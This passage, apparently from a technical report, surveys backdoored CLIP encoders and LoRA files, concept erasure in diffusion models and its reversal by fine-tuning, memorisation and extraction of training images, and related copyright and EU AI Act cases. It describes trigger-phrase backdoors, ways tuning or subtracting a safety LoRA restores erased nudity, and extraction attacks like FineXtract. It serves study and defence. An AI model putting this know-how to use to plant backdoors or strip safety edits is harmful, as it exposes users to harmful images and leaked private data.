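| Class-wise text prompts | seven attacks, CLIP ResNet-50 | 85.17 | 0.39 | 58.87 | 58.86 |
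| Repulsive visual prompts | BadCLIP, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 99.83 | 2.76 | 61.33 | 61.81 |
| CLIP-Inspector's repair | dormant, CLIP | 60.41 | 2.15 | 95.10 | 95.07 |
| Fine-Pruning | dormant, ResNet-50 | 87.05 | 20.13 | 92.87 | 61.69 |
| Fine-Pruning, then more clean tuning | dormant, ResNet-50 | 87.05 | 47.63 | 92.87 | 92.38 |
| MIMIC, then more clean tuning | dormant, ResNet-50 | 87.05 | 6.70 to 47.49 | 92.87 | not listed |
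| MARTINI, then more clean tuning | dormant, ResNet-50 | 99.51 | 81.50 | 92.21 | 91.83 |
| DeDe | dormant, ResNet-50 | 87.05 | 17.68 | 92.87 | rejects 79% of clean images |

Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. It lowered accuracy by 31 points, and tuning the model again to recover that accuracy brought back much of the backdoor. MIMIC trains the model to imitate a clean reference encoder. It worked best when the reference was in fact clean, but a user who has such an encoder could use it instead. MARTINI retrains the model on reconstructed triggers and achieved little. DeDe filters out suspicious images, and it reduced attack success mostly because it rejected nearly every image.

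CLIP-Inspector flagged all five attacked CLIP models, and its repair removed essentially the whole backdoor. The attack success rate after repair was 2.15%, which is what a clean model would score, because with 45 classes about 2.2% of images belong to the target class. But the test included no clean models, so it didn't measure the false-alarm rate, and it covered only CLIP.

### Backdoored LoRA files for image generators

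Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, demonstrated a backdoored LoRA in the laboratory. They assume that an attacker publishes a LoRA that works as advertised and that users load it into an unmodified base model. The trigger is an ordinary phrase. In one test, "a photo of a car" produced a car, but "a photo of a cool car" produced a cat, a dog or a plane, depending on the version.

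The attack worked 99.8% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% with SDXL. Images for ordinary prompts matched their text almost as well as those made with a clean LoRA (CLIP score 31.4 versus 32.4). Simply training a standard LoRA on poisoned images worked only 5.4% of the time, so a careless attacker would probably fail.

Combining several LoRA files, as users often do, didn't remove the backdoor. With four backdoored files loaded together, the attack success rate was still 91.6%, though images for ordinary prompts matched their text less well. With LoRA files for artistic styles, the trigger produced graphic content such as violence or nudity in 75% to 88% of images.

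Liu and Zhang's TokenScanner checks a LoRA file without generating any images. A trigger word usually recurs in many of the attacker's training prompts, so the LoRA's weight changes come to respond strongly to it. The scanner inserts every word or word piece w in CLIP's vocabulary into a few simple prompts and calculates

$$S(w) = \text{median}\big(\lVert \Delta W_K h(w)\rVert\,\lVert \Delta W_V h(w)\rVert\big)$$

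Here h(w) is the text encoder's output for w, and $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$ are the LoRA's changes to the key and value matrices in cross-attention. The median is over layers and prompts. If a few words score far above the rest, the file is suspicious. A separate score covers LoRA files that change the text encoder. A scan takes at most a few seconds.

Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored files and 840 popular public ones that they treated as clean. The scanner caught 96.55% of the backdoored files, including all 240 made with Lyu and colleagues' method, and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the others. That false-alarm rate is high for a sharing platform. If one file in 1,000 were backdoored, a scan of 100,000 files would catch about 97 of the 100 bad ones and flag about 10,900 good ones. The scanner also lists the most suspicious words, and the top five included part of the real trigger 99.4%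 of the time, so a user can check a warning by generating a few images with each of those words.

*LoRango* (2026) describes an attack that uses two LoRA files. Each file works as advertised on its own, but loading both redirects image generation. The attack needs no trigger word in the prompt, so scanning each file separately for suspicious words may find nothing.

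## How later tuning brings back content removed from image models

Stable Diffusion was trained on web images that included nudity, violence and the work of living artists, and it can generate all of these. Its first release came with a filter that replaces unsafe images with black ones, but anyone who runs the model can turn it off. Concept erasure instead edits the weights so that the model no longer generates a chosen subject, style or kind of content.

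When users tune a model from which a developer has erased a concept, the erased content can come back even if the images they tune it on are harmless. Researchers call this concept resurgence. How much comes back depends heavily on the erasure method.

### ESD trains the model away from a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which needs only the concept's name and no images. A frozen copy of the original U-Net, $\varepsilon_{\theta_0}$, supplies the training target. For a concept c, the edited network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict

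$$\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \;\leftarrow\; \varepsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\varepsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, c) - \varepsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change that the concept's name makes to the noise prediction. Guidance amplifies this change during image generation, and ESD reverses it with strength η.

Suppose the original network predicts 0.2 for one value in the latent without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The name adds 0.3, so with η = 1 the edited network learns to predict −0.1. With a guidance weight of 7.5, the original model uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, the edited model uses 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, so asking for Van Gogh pushes the image away from his style.

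ESD trains the model for 1,000 steps on partly denoised images that the model generates itself. The ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept, which makes it suitable for removing an artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers and is better suited to removing nudity, which the model can generate even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

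Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 796 images with exposed body parts from 4,703 prompts in I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. ESD-u reduced this to 134. Raising η from 1 to 10 removed more of the nudity (92% instead of 83%), but increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that nobody could circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights, but later tuning experiments contradict this.

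### UCE rewrites what a name retrieves

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method behind the debiased "CEO" images, needs no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit only the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. To erase an artist's name with text encoding $c_i$, the developer picks a replacement $c_i^*$, such as "art". The new matrix W should treat the name as the old matrix $W_0$ treated the replacement, and leave a list P of other concepts alone:

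$$\min_W \sum_{i\in E} \lVert W c_i - W_0 c_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j\rVert^2$$

Here E is the set of concepts to erase. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i\in E} W_0 c_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j\in P} W_0 c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j\in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

To remove nudity, the edit replaces the concept with the empty prompt. The edit takes less than a minute and can erase the styles of about 100 artists before image quality drops much. When 500 were erased, image quality collapsed.

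UCE changes what a concept's name retrieves but leaves the rest of the U-Net unchanged, so the model can probably still draw the concept if something other than its name triggers it.

MACE, a third method, combines the two approaches. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it trains a LoRA for each concept and fuses the LoRAs with a closed-form step, which lets it erase up to 100 concepts at once.

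### Seven methods before and after harmless tuning

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested ESD, UCE, MACE and four other methods that retrain some of the weights (SDD, SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff). Their four tasks were erasing 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment).

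They then tuned each edited model on images from the same domain that did not contain the erased concepts. For example, they used photos of other celebrities to tune a model from which 100 celebrities had been erased. The table shows how often automatic classifiers recognised the erased content in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after this tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
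|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.14 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.10 | 0.19 → 0.99 | 0.55 → 0.84 |
| SDD | 0.56 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.10 | 0.00 → 0.36 | not usable |
| EraseDiff | 0.00 → 0.69 | 0.00 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.32 → 0.88 |
| SHS | 0.08 → 0.89 | 0.00 → 0.13 | 0.40 → 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.85 |
| SalUn | 0.36 → 0.94 | 0.00 → 0.10 | 0.83 → 0.91 | 0.84 → 0.87 |
| MACE | 0.04 → 0.39 | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.28 → 0.32 |
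| UCE | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.65 → 0.67 |

Tuning almost completely reversed several of the erasures. With ESD, recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 0.14 to 0.95. MACE resisted tuning better, though recognition of the celebrities still rose from 0.04 to 0.39. Its rise for Iron Man, from 0.10 to 0.27, could be chance, because the uncertainty on the second figure is 0.17.

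UCE's scores stayed near zero on three tasks. Its score for unsafe content was also stable, but it was already 0.65 before tuning. The test used prompts with at least a 70% probability of producing an inappropriate image, so UCE had apparently removed little unsafe content that tuning could bring back. UCE can easily redirect a name, but violence can appear in response to many different words.

Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's other erasures last because it maps each concept directly to a more general one, such as "a celebrity". Tuning with LoRA after UCE brought back nothing, and tuning all the weights brought back a little.

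After tuning, an erased concept can also appear when the prompt doesn't name it. For example, a model from which cars had been erased sometimes generated a car when prompted for an airplane. This happened with the erasure methods UCE, ESD, MACE and SDD, each in at least one test. A developer who checks only prompts that name the erased concept would miss the problem.

A little tuning can bring back erased content. After MACE had erased ten celebrities from a model, 20 steps of tuning on 250 portraits of other celebrities were enough to restore some of the ten. Those portraits share many features with the erased faces, so tuning on unrelated images, such as pictures of teapots, might restore less.

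In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) tuned models first on images close to the erased concept, then on more distant ones. A golf ball erased with ESD-u came back after 50 images, while Van Gogh's style, erased with ESD-x, didn't come back. UCE had failed to erase the golf ball even before tuning, when a classifier still recognised it in 80% of images. Tests for resurgence therefore need a score from before tuning as well as after. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that UCE is sensitive to its settings and to the format of the text embeddings.

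### Why erased concepts return

If d is a direction in weight space that controls the erased concept and g is the gradient of the tuning loss, a training step of size μ changes the weights along d by $-\mu\,g\cdot d$. This change is zero only if g and d are perpendicular. If the erased concept is a celebrity's face and the model is tuned on other faces, they are unlikely to be perpendicular, because the faces share features.

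The overlap alone doesn't determine whether a tuning step restores the concept or suppresses it further. But erasure can damage features that ordinary pictures need. ESD-u, for example, reduced recognition from 78% to 63% for objects it wasn't supposed to erase. Tuning on ordinary pictures then favors changes that repair those features, and these changes could also restore the erased concept.

Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simple model that predicts noise with a single matrix W. Erasure sets W to zero along a set of forgotten directions C. If $P_C$ is the projection onto these directions, the tuning gradient satisfies

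$$\lVert P_C \nabla_W L\rVert_F \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where γ measures the overlap between the forgotten directions and the directions of the tuning gradients. If γ is positive, tuning immediately starts to change W along C again. The effect on the gradient is strongest at the noisier time steps, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is small.

A second bound covers the size of the resulting change in the weights:

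$$\lVert P_C\,\Delta W\rVert_F \;\ge\; \frac{2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\bar\alpha_t\,\lambda + (1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

Here λ is the largest variance of the tuning images along the forgotten directions. If the images vary little in those directions, λ is small, and even a weak gradient can lead to a large change.

They conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever there is any overlap, but these bounds don't prove that. They define γ as the smallest overlap among the tuning directions, so γ is zero if even one direction is perpendicular to C. Both bounds then guarantee nothing, however much the other directions overlap. The analysis also covers only linear models, a limitation they acknowledge.

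Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, erased nudity from Stable Diffusion with one LoRA, then trained a second LoRA on harmless Pokémon pictures. Nudity returned early in training, before the model had learned the cartoon style. When they subtracted the second LoRA from the original model, that model generated less nudity, even with explicit prompts, so part of what the second LoRA had learned was the reverse of the erasure.

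### Tests on edited Stable Diffusion and FLUX models

In their 2025 experiments, He and colleagues used UCE to remove unsafe content as well as bias. They tuned the edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on anime images, generated an image for each of 50 unsafe prompts and had people rate the results.

| Rating | Original | Edited with UCE | Edited, then full fine-tuning | Edited, then LoRA | Edited, then DoRA |
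|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 28 | 36 | 39 | 31 | 42 |
| Unsafe | 10 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Undecided | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Blocked by the filter | 8 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The number of images rated unsafe rose after all three kinds of tuning, but these counts are hard to interpret because the filter blocked seven of the edited model's images, which nobody could rate. If every blocked image was unsafe, the totals are 18 for the original model, 9 for the edited one, 8 after full fine-tuning, 15 after LoRA and 5 after DoRA. In that case, only LoRA raised the total above the edited model's. He and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that DoRA reverses edits most, but it didn't here.

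The filter blocked nothing from FLUX.1-schnell, a newer transformer-based generator. Editing reduced its unsafe images from 11 to 3 out of 50, and tuning then raised them to 7. The increase is consistent with resurgence, but a difference of four images could easily be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues saw a larger change in a related model, FLUX.1-dev, after 2,000 steps of LoRA training on Pokémon pictures. The share of generated images with an artist's signature rose from 3% to 25%, although the tuning pictures contained none. Black Forest Labs hasn't published how it made the model avoid such content, so it is unclear what the tuning undid.

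### Safety LoRAs that stay out of tuning

The simplest remedy is to repeat the erasure after tuning. With UCE this takes less than a minute, but users need to know which concepts the developer erased.

Kim and colleagues propose keeping the erasure in a separate file. Normally, a user trains a new update $\Delta W_{\text{tune}}$ while the safety edit is active, so the update can learn to undo it. In their method, Modular LoRA, the user removes the safety LoRA, trains the new one on the original weights, and merges both afterwards:

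$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W^{*}_{\text{tune}}$$

The asterisk marks an update trained without the safety LoRA, so training does not push the update to reverse the safety edit.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a safety LoRA trained with ESD reduced the share of images with exposed body parts from 56.5% to 4.5%. After tuning on three anime-style datasets, the share averaged 17.1% with ordinary LoRA and 6.1% with Modular LoRA. The difference was larger for a safety LoRA trained with SDD, where the share averaged 29.1% with ordinary LoRA and 1.8% with Modular LoRA.

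Results for other harmful content were weaker, mostly because the erasure was less effective. The ESD safety LoRA reduced the share of inappropriate images only from 82.0% to 41.4%. The share averaged 66.6% after ordinary tuning and 48.7% with Modular LoRA.

The method works only if the user merges the safety file again, and anyone who leaves it out has the original model. It therefore suits a company that tunes models for customers without giving them the weights, but offers little protection for an open release. The safety file can also be misused. Subtracting it instead of adding it made the model generate nudity from a mild prompt.

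### ResAlign simulates tuning during erasure

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, try to find weights that stay safe after someone else tunes them. Their method, ResAlign, minimises

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

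The first term falls as the model gets worse at denoising harmful images. R penalises changes to the model's predictions for ordinary prompts. The last term penalises any harmful ability that returns after a simulated round of tuning, which turns the weights θ into $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$.

The difficulty is working out how the starting weights affect harm after tuning. Tracing that effect back through every tuning step would take too much memory. ResAlign instead assumes that tuning finds a good solution close to where it started:

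$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} \approx \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{tune}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

The constant ρ sets how far tuning can move. Under this assumption, the gradient with respect to the starting weights is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) = (I+\rho H)^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{tuned}}} L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}})$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the tuning loss. In directions where that loss curves steeply, tuning will largely override the starting weights, so the formula gives those directions little influence. ResAlign finds an approximate answer in a few iterations without ever storing H.

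The simulation varies the dataset, the tuning method and its settings, so that the protection isn't specific to one of them. Li and colleagues report that ResAlign kept models safer than earlier methods did across many kinds of tuning.

### SHACE leaves stable attention heads unedited

A method called SHACE limits which parts of the network the erasure may change. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tuned the original Stable Diffusion on unrelated subjects and measured how much the direction and size of each head's output changed. Some heads' outputs hardly changed. After an erased model was tuned, these stable heads also had the outputs closest to the original model's, so Li and colleagues reasoned that an edit stored there would be easy to lose.

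SHACE freezes the 30 most stable heads in the cross-attention layers and erases the concept through the remaining weights, using a target like ESD's. In the main test, the erased concept was a gun, and the later tuning used four photos of a dog. The table shows the share of tests in which the model still generated a gun. The adversarial prompts come from an automated search for wording that gets around the erasure.

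| Method | Ordinary prompts, before tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | Adversarial prompts, before tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| UCE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| ResAlign | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| SHACE | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

With ordinary prompts, SHACE's score rose from 0.00 to 0.06 after DreamBooth and to 0.02 after LoRA or Custom Diffusion. Its lead over ResAlign on these prompts is tiny. Most of the scores are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 test prompts, so 0.06 and 0.08 probably differ by one image. SHACE's lead was larger with two tuning methods that weren't used to choose the heads. It scored 0.04 with both, while ResAlign scored 0.14 and 0.12.

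Freezing heads clearly helps. With none frozen, DreamBooth raised the score from 0.00 to 0.34. But which heads are frozen may not matter much. After DreamBooth, the score was 0.04 with either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads frozen, slightly better than the 0.06 for SHACE, which freezes the stable heads. Freezing the stable heads did work better against adversarial prompts, with a score of 0.16 compared with 0.42 for random heads and 0.38 for the least stable. Most of that gap existed before tuning, so it mainly reflects a better initial erasure.

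Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor other weight-editing methods can guarantee protection against deliberate relearning. For example, tuning the model on pictures of guns directly trains it to draw them again.

### Adversarial prompts

The adversarial scores show that much of the erased content is still in the model before any tuning. ESD generated a gun for only 2% of ordinary prompts, but for 20% of the adversarial prompts in the table and 47% of those from a second search method. In these cases, ESD had made ordinary prompts unlikely to produce a gun without removing the model's ability to draw one.

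Tuning often makes adversarial prompts more effective. After DreamBooth tuning, UCE's score rose by 0.02 on ordinary prompts and by 0.12 on adversarial ones. A developer who tests only with the concept's plain name could therefore miss that the erasure had weakened.

A low score on an adversarial search means only that the search failed to find a working prompt, and a better search might succeed. After DreamBooth tuning, ESD's score on the second search fell from 0.47 to 0.24, even though its scores on the other two tests rose sharply. One kind of adversarial test is therefore not enough to judge an erasure.

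### Filtering the pretraining data instead

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images from the training data before training a new model. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, the model generated 417 images with exposed body parts, about half as many as version 1.4 but three times as many as ESD-u. Evidently, either some explicit images had passed the filter or the model had learned enough from milder ones to generate nudity.

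Those counts were made before any later tuning. Filtering should have an advantage after tuning, because a model that has seen few explicit images has less hidden ability for harmless tuning to bring back. A fair comparison would tune Stable Diffusion 2.0 and an ESD model on the same harmless pictures and repeat the counts.

Filtering the training data is a much less practical way to respond to new problems. Training on the filtered data took about 150,000 GPU-hours, so a developer can't repeat it each time an artist objects, whereas UCE can erase the artist's name in under a minute. The side effects of filtering are also hard to predict. Gandikota and colleagues note that removing toxic content can introduce new biases, and users complained that Stable Diffusion 2.0 made worse images.

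*HOSE* (2026) describes data cleaning and output filters as a necessary first line of defence that users can often bypass through prompts or tuning. Pan, Gao and colleagues warn in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* that malicious tuning can make a model produce harmful images even after filtering or erasure. Li and colleagues cite evidence that 20 steps of training on harmful images can restore most of the ability that erasure removed.

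## Where the training data came from and who answers for adapted models

Only OpenAI can inspect the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, because it published the model's weights but not the data. LAION, the German non-profit whose data trained Stable Diffusion, published lists of links to the images. Much of what outsiders know about illegal, private or copyrighted pictures in the training data of image models comes from such lists.

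### What outsiders can check

OpenAI described how it collected CLIP's data, and in 2023 researchers at Meta followed that description to collect 400 million image-text pairs of their own. Their ViT-B/16 model, MetaCLIP, reached 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for CLIP. So others can reproduce the collection method, but a photographer still can't check whether OpenAI's dataset contained a particular picture.

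LAION tried to recreate CLIP's dataset as a public one. It took images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used their alt text (descriptions for people who can't see the images) as captions. It then used CLIP to discard pairs that didn't match, so the public dataset's contents depend partly on a model whose training data is undisclosed. LAION released LAION-400M in August 2021 and LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion pairs, in March 2022.

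LAION-400M is a public list of picture captions and web addresses that doesn't include the pictures themselves. Anyone can search it for a name or a website, and the audit of the people shown in its pictures was possible only because the list was public. An attacker can also use the list, for example by buying an expired web domain and putting a different picture at the old address.

The lists also go out of date as websites delete or replace pictures. DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 successor with 12.8 billion pairs, stores a hash of each image, which is a short code computed from the file. If a downloaded picture's hash doesn't match the stored one, the picture has changed, but the original can't be recovered from the hash.

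### Illegal and private images

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. That is about one in 1.8 million image-text pairs, so checking a random sample would probably have missed them. Thiel relied largely on matching images against databases of known abuse material, a method that can't detect images missing from those databases.

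LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations.

Personal data is much more common. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool and estimated that at least 136,000 of its images show people's résumés. CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, but the paper estimates that it misses at least 100 million real faces. That estimate is plausible, since the face detector found only about 91% of faces in the developers' own test. Users can also turn the blurring off.

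People can ask for their data to be removed, but they first have to find out it is there. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, a LAION author replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible. Hong and colleagues argue that privacy laws make the problem worse by exempting "publicly available" information, which can cover a résumé its owner never meant for AI training.

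Deleting a picture's link from a training dataset does not change a model that has already trained on the picture. The developer can retrain the model, which is expensive, or erase the concept from it, which later tuning can reverse. The developer can also withdraw the model, as Runway did in August 2024 when it removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Other people's copies stayed online, and models adapted from it kept working.

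Cleaning the training data therefore mainly helps future models. Even for them it may not be enough, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 could still generate nudity after its developers filtered out explicit images.

### Near-copies of training images

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion. They took the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were almost identical, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised a training image and compared the results with the original.

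The team found 94 near-copies using a strict measure of pixel distance, and 109 by eye. The higher count is about one in 3,200 of the images they tried, which were the ones most likely to be memorised. Most of the extracted images appeared at least 100 times in the training data, and more than half were photographs of a recognisable person.

The training loss explains why duplicates matter. Suppose the training set contains latents $z_i$, each repeated $m_i$ times, all with the same caption. The guess at the clean latent that minimises the loss is then a weighted average of the training latents:

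$$\hat z(z_t) = \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad w_i \propto m_i\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

Near the end of generation, the noise is so small that one training image has a weight close to 1 and the rest have weights close to 0. A network that minimised the loss perfectly would therefore generate only copies of its training images. A picture repeated 100 times in the training data would start with 100 times the weight of a picture that appeared once.

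Stable Diffusion has too few weights to fit its training set closely. Carlini and colleagues put the set at 160 million images, or about five U-Net weights per image, while the latent that encodes a single image has 16,384 numbers. Memorising one image reduces the loss very little unless that image appears many times in the set.

Removing duplicate training images reduces memorisation but doesn't prevent it. Carlini and colleagues extracted 1,280 training images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny images. After they removed about 5,000 duplicates and retrained the model, they could still extract 986. They also extracted three images from Google's Imagen that appeared only once in its training data, although the same search on 10,000 unusual images extracted none from Stable Diffusion.

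A looser definition of copying gives a much higher figure. In 2022, Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues used a copy-detection network and found that about 1.9% of the images Stable Diffusion generated closely resembled a training image. Their count includes pictures that reproduce only an object or a background, so it doesn't contradict the lower figure.

### Extraction from models tuned on a few pictures

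Training images are easier to extract from adapted models. A rank-4 LoRA for Stable Diffusion has about 797,000 parameters. If it is trained on four photos, it has about 199,000 parameters per photo, 12 times as many as there are numbers in a photo's latent, which is more than enough to memorise all four.

Training time also affects whether a model memorises its training images. In 2025, Tony Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on different numbers of face photos. The models needed about the same number of training steps to generate good images, but the number of steps before they started memorising grew in proportion to the number of photos. With a handful of photos, memorisation can therefore begin soon after the results start to look good, or even before.

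FineXtract, a 2024 attack by Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues, recovers tuning images by comparing an adapted model with its base. At each denoising step, it exaggerates the difference between their noise predictions:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{base}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{tuned}}-\varepsilon_{\text{base}}), \qquad w>1$$

This is the formula that strengthens a prompt's effect, with the base model's prediction in place of the prediction without text. It pushes images towards whatever the tuning added. The attack then groups similar outputs and takes the most typical image from each group. In most cases it recovered about 20% of the tuning images, and it also worked on some models that people had shared online.

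Someone who shares a LoRA of their own face should assume that strangers can recover some of the photos used to train it. The risk is more serious for a clinic that tunes an image generator on patients' scans, because publishing the adapted model could disclose medical records.

### The German case against LAION

A photographer sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building the dataset. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of the Federal Court of Justice's announcement, LAION downloaded a preview image in the second half of 2021, used software to check that the image matched its description, and kept only the link and the text. The picture came from an agency whose website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

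The photographer lost in Hamburg in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. The appeal court's press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), gives two separate grounds. First, German law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns and other information) unless the rights holder has objected in machine-readable form. The court found that the agency's objection wasn't machine-readable. Second, the court accepted that LAION had copied the picture for scientific research, even though companies can use the resulting dataset.

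The first ground may be less useful for newer datasets. According to CEPIC, the appeal court found that the photographer hadn't shown that software could read a plain-language notice in 2021. Language models can easily read such notices now, so a court might decide differently about a picture downloaded in 2026.

The Federal Court of Justice heard the photographer's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report, describes a dispute over whether LAION's check counts as data mining. The photographer's lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the check a textbook example of data mining. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said that the court might have to refer open questions to the European Court of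 Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

Even a final win for LAION wouldn't settle whether companies may train models on its data, because the case concerns only the making of the dataset. Legal opinions on training conflict. In a case about a language model, the Munich regional court held that the mining exception covers copying to build a training dataset but not copying during training (LG München I, 2025). That case is on appeal. In July 2026, the same court prohibited a company from copying several songs without consent to train a music generator, and the order covers copying in the United States (LG München I, 2026).

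Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the European Court of Justice, takes the opposite view. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he considers training on protected works generally lawful under the EU's mining exception if the developer has lawful access and doesn't use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. His opinion of 3 November 2026 isn't binding, though the court often follows such opinions. He also considers the questions about training inadmissible in that case, so the court may not answer them.

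### Getty Images v Stability AI

The High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) that Stable Diffusion's weights are not an unlawful copy, which matters to people who download or adapt the model. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about the training because it had no UK connection, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Getty had also dropped a claim about generated images after Stability AI blocked the prompts used to generate them.

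The main remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK. The judge accepted that such a copy can be intangible, like a file. But she found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* lists several other points that Stability AI lost and that would matter if a higher court disagreed about storage. There was evidence that Getty's pictures had been used in training, probably in the United States. Offering the weights for download in the UK counted as importing them. If the model had been an infringing copy, Stability AI would have known or had reason to know it, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermarks appeared.

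The finding on storage is convincing for most training images but less so for those that Carlini and colleagues extracted. The Munich court took a different view of memorisation in 2025, holding that a language model contained copies of song lyrics it could reproduce from simple prompts. A LoRA that has memorised four photographs by a professional photographer would be harder to defend than Stable Diffusion as a whole.

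Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that Getty received permission to appeal on the copyright point, while Stability AI was refused permission to appeal against a finding of trade mark infringement. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, anyone who offers Stable Diffusion or a full adapted copy for download in the UK could face a similar claim. The risk should be lower for a separate LoRA file, because it contains none of the base model's weights.

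Lawsuits over the training itself continue in the United States. In one, a car photography company accuses Stability AI, Runway and the art site DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission (Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*).

### Data summaries and modified models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, including one with open weights, to publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's template, the provider names large public datasets, describes other sources, and lists the web domains from which it scraped the most data (the top 10%, with a lower requirement for small companies). A photographer could learn from the summary that a provider had scraped an agency's website, but not whether the provider took a particular picture. Providers of models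 released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Someone who modifies such a model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computation as the test:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If the modifier doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model, the limit is a third of $10^{23}$ operations. A modifier who exceeds the limit has duties only for the modification and must, for example, summarise the new training data.

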